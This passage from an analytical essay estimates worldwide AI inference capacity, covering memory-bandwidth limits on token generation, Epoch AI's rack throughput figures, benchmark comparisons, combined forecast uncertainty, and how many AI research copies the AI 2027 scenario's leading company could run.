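Most of the difficulty is in the third term, because a language model works in two stages that are limited by different parts of a chip. The model first processes all the tokens in a user's request together. This takes a lot of arithmetic, so the chip's operations per second limit the speed. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. For every token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, along with a stored record of the conversation called the KV cache, so this stage is limited by memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips read from memory.

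Epoch AI calculated how long an answer takes with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on one of Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 racks. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes and the rack reads 576 terabytes per second, so one pass through them takes 0.87 milliseconds. An answer of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 passes, or 0.87 seconds. Each pass can serve many users at once, and each additional user adds only about half a millisecond to the whole answer, for reading that user's cache.

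With 100 users, the rack therefore takes about 0.92 seconds to write 100,000 tokens, or 109,000 tokens per second. With 800 users, it takes 1.27 seconds to write 800,000 tokens, or 630,000 tokens per second. Above about 870 users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and adding users no longer raises total throughput.

Real systems do worse. Epoch AI compared its full model with 111 test runs and concluded that chips achieve about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth. This cut its estimate for a rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. Applied to all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, the method gives these totals:

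| Tokens in each request | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

The same chips produce 40 times as many tokens with short requests as with long ones. Coding agents are at the low end of that range because their requests include a long history of earlier steps. A forecaster who predicted the number of chips exactly could still be far off on the number of tokens by misjudging how long requests would be.

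The totals also depend on how many racks exist. Epoch AI assumed that all of these chips were in 72-GPU racks, which would fill 48,000 racks. Morgan Stanley and KGI estimated that manufacturers shipped only 25,000 to 29,000 in 2025.

### Why operations per second mislead

Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which scores chips relative to Nvidia's GB300 and includes improvements in memory and chip-to-chip links that are not reflected in H100-equivalents (H100e). By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and a forecast based on 8-bit computing power would have been too low by a factor of 1.8.

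The gap is even larger per unit of power. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a benchmark that counts how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 racks serve up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200. Dean estimated that operations per watt improved only about 1.5-fold between those two generations. NVIDIA's figure is a vendor's best case for one model and one speed target, but even a fraction of that gain would make a forecast based on gigawatts and operations per watt far too low.

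It would be a mistake to assume that inference capacity will keep outgrowing computing power by a factor of 1.8 every year until 2030. Over five years, the difference would reach a factor of 17. Part of the recent gain came from moving from eight-GPU servers to 72-GPU racks, which the industry can do only once. Memory bandwidth has been growing 4.1-fold a year, compared with 3.4-fold for computing power in Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate. As bandwidth catches up, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again, and inference capacity can grow no faster than computing power.

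Inference capacity also depends on the speed that users expect, so a capacity figure means little without the speed that goes with it. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack that MLCommons, which runs industry benchmarks, published in November 2026. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 for each user. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens per second, five times as many, but the total fell by a factor of 61, to 804. Five requests is a very light load, and a system tuned for speed would waste less capacity.

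The share of chips used for inference depends partly on how inference is defined. Dean estimated that a leading AI company would use 30% of its computing power in 2025 to serve customers. Generating training data, automating research and monitoring other models also involve running trained models, and counting them brings the total to 55%. Many other AI chips never run a large language model. Google and Meta, for example, use a good part of theirs to choose which posts and ads people see.

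The last term is average load. Epoch AI assumes in its totals that every rack always runs at full load. If inference servers average only 20% of their computing capacity by 2030, as Berkeley Lab assumes, companies will serve a small fraction of the tokens the chips could produce.

These errors partly cancel if they are independent. Suppose total computing power is uncertain by a factor of 2.5, the gain from memory and networking by 2, and the inference share and the average load by 1.5 each. The combined factor is

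exp(√((ln 2.5)² + (ln 2)² + 2(ln 1.5)²)) ≈ 3.6

If all four errors went in the same direction, the combined error would be a factor of 11. Only the first of the four error estimates comes from the analysis above, and the other three are rough judgments. The estimates also assume a fixed model, request length and speed. Varying the request length alone can change the answer 40-fold.

### How many copies of an AI could run?

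For *AI 2027*, Dean projected that the world would have 100 million H100e at the end of 2027, and that the scenario's leading company would use 15% to 20% of them. The company would devote 6% of its share, about 1 million H100e, to running AIs that do research. Dean calculated that this would support about a million copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human.

The calculation assumes the company will have its own inference chips, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory and 720 terabytes per second of bandwidth. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes, and setting aside some memory for other uses leaves 11 terabytes for the copies' caches. Dean estimated that this is enough for 440 copies. To produce one token for every copy, the chip must read the model and the caches, 16 terabytes in total, which it can do 45 times a second. A thousand chips could run 440,000 copies at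 45 tokens per second each.

The company could instead run fewer copies faster. If it spread the model over groups of ten chips and ran ten copies on each group, a thousand chips would support 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but total output would be one-fifteenth as high.

Dean's summary implies at least 1.9 times as much total output as the table for the last quarter of 2027. The summary gives a million copies producing 500 words per second each, while the table gives 600,000 copies producing 430 tokens per second each. The ratio is a minimum because an average word is more than one token. The table may describe the average for the quarter, while the summary describes the end of it.

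If the model, its speed and the company's share of capacity stay the same, a threefold error in projected capacity produces a threefold error in the number of copies the company can run. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world will have about 134 million H100e at the end of 2027, enough for the company to run 1.3 million copies. It could run 3 million if the total were 300 million, and about 330,000 if it were 33 million. Under the same assumptions, the company could run 6.4 million copies in 2030 if sales doubled each year and 49 million if they tripled.

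Other assumptions can matter more than the number of chips. The model dimensions that Dean lists would leave room for only about 44 copies per chip, a tenth of the stated number, unless the model compresses its cache about tenfold. Compression is plausible, since Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache. Dean also assumes that each copy keeps 20,000 tokens in memory. At 128,000 tokens, the same memory would hold about a sixth as many copies. The specialized chips account for another factor of two, because they have twice as much bandwidth per H100e as an H100.

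The choice of model can change the answer even more. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, an Epoch AI report estimates that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models. Dean's million copies would use about 1% of the world's computing power, so all of it could run about 100 million copies. Epoch AI's upper bound is 20 times higher, although the world now has only about half the computing power that Dean projected for the end of 2027.
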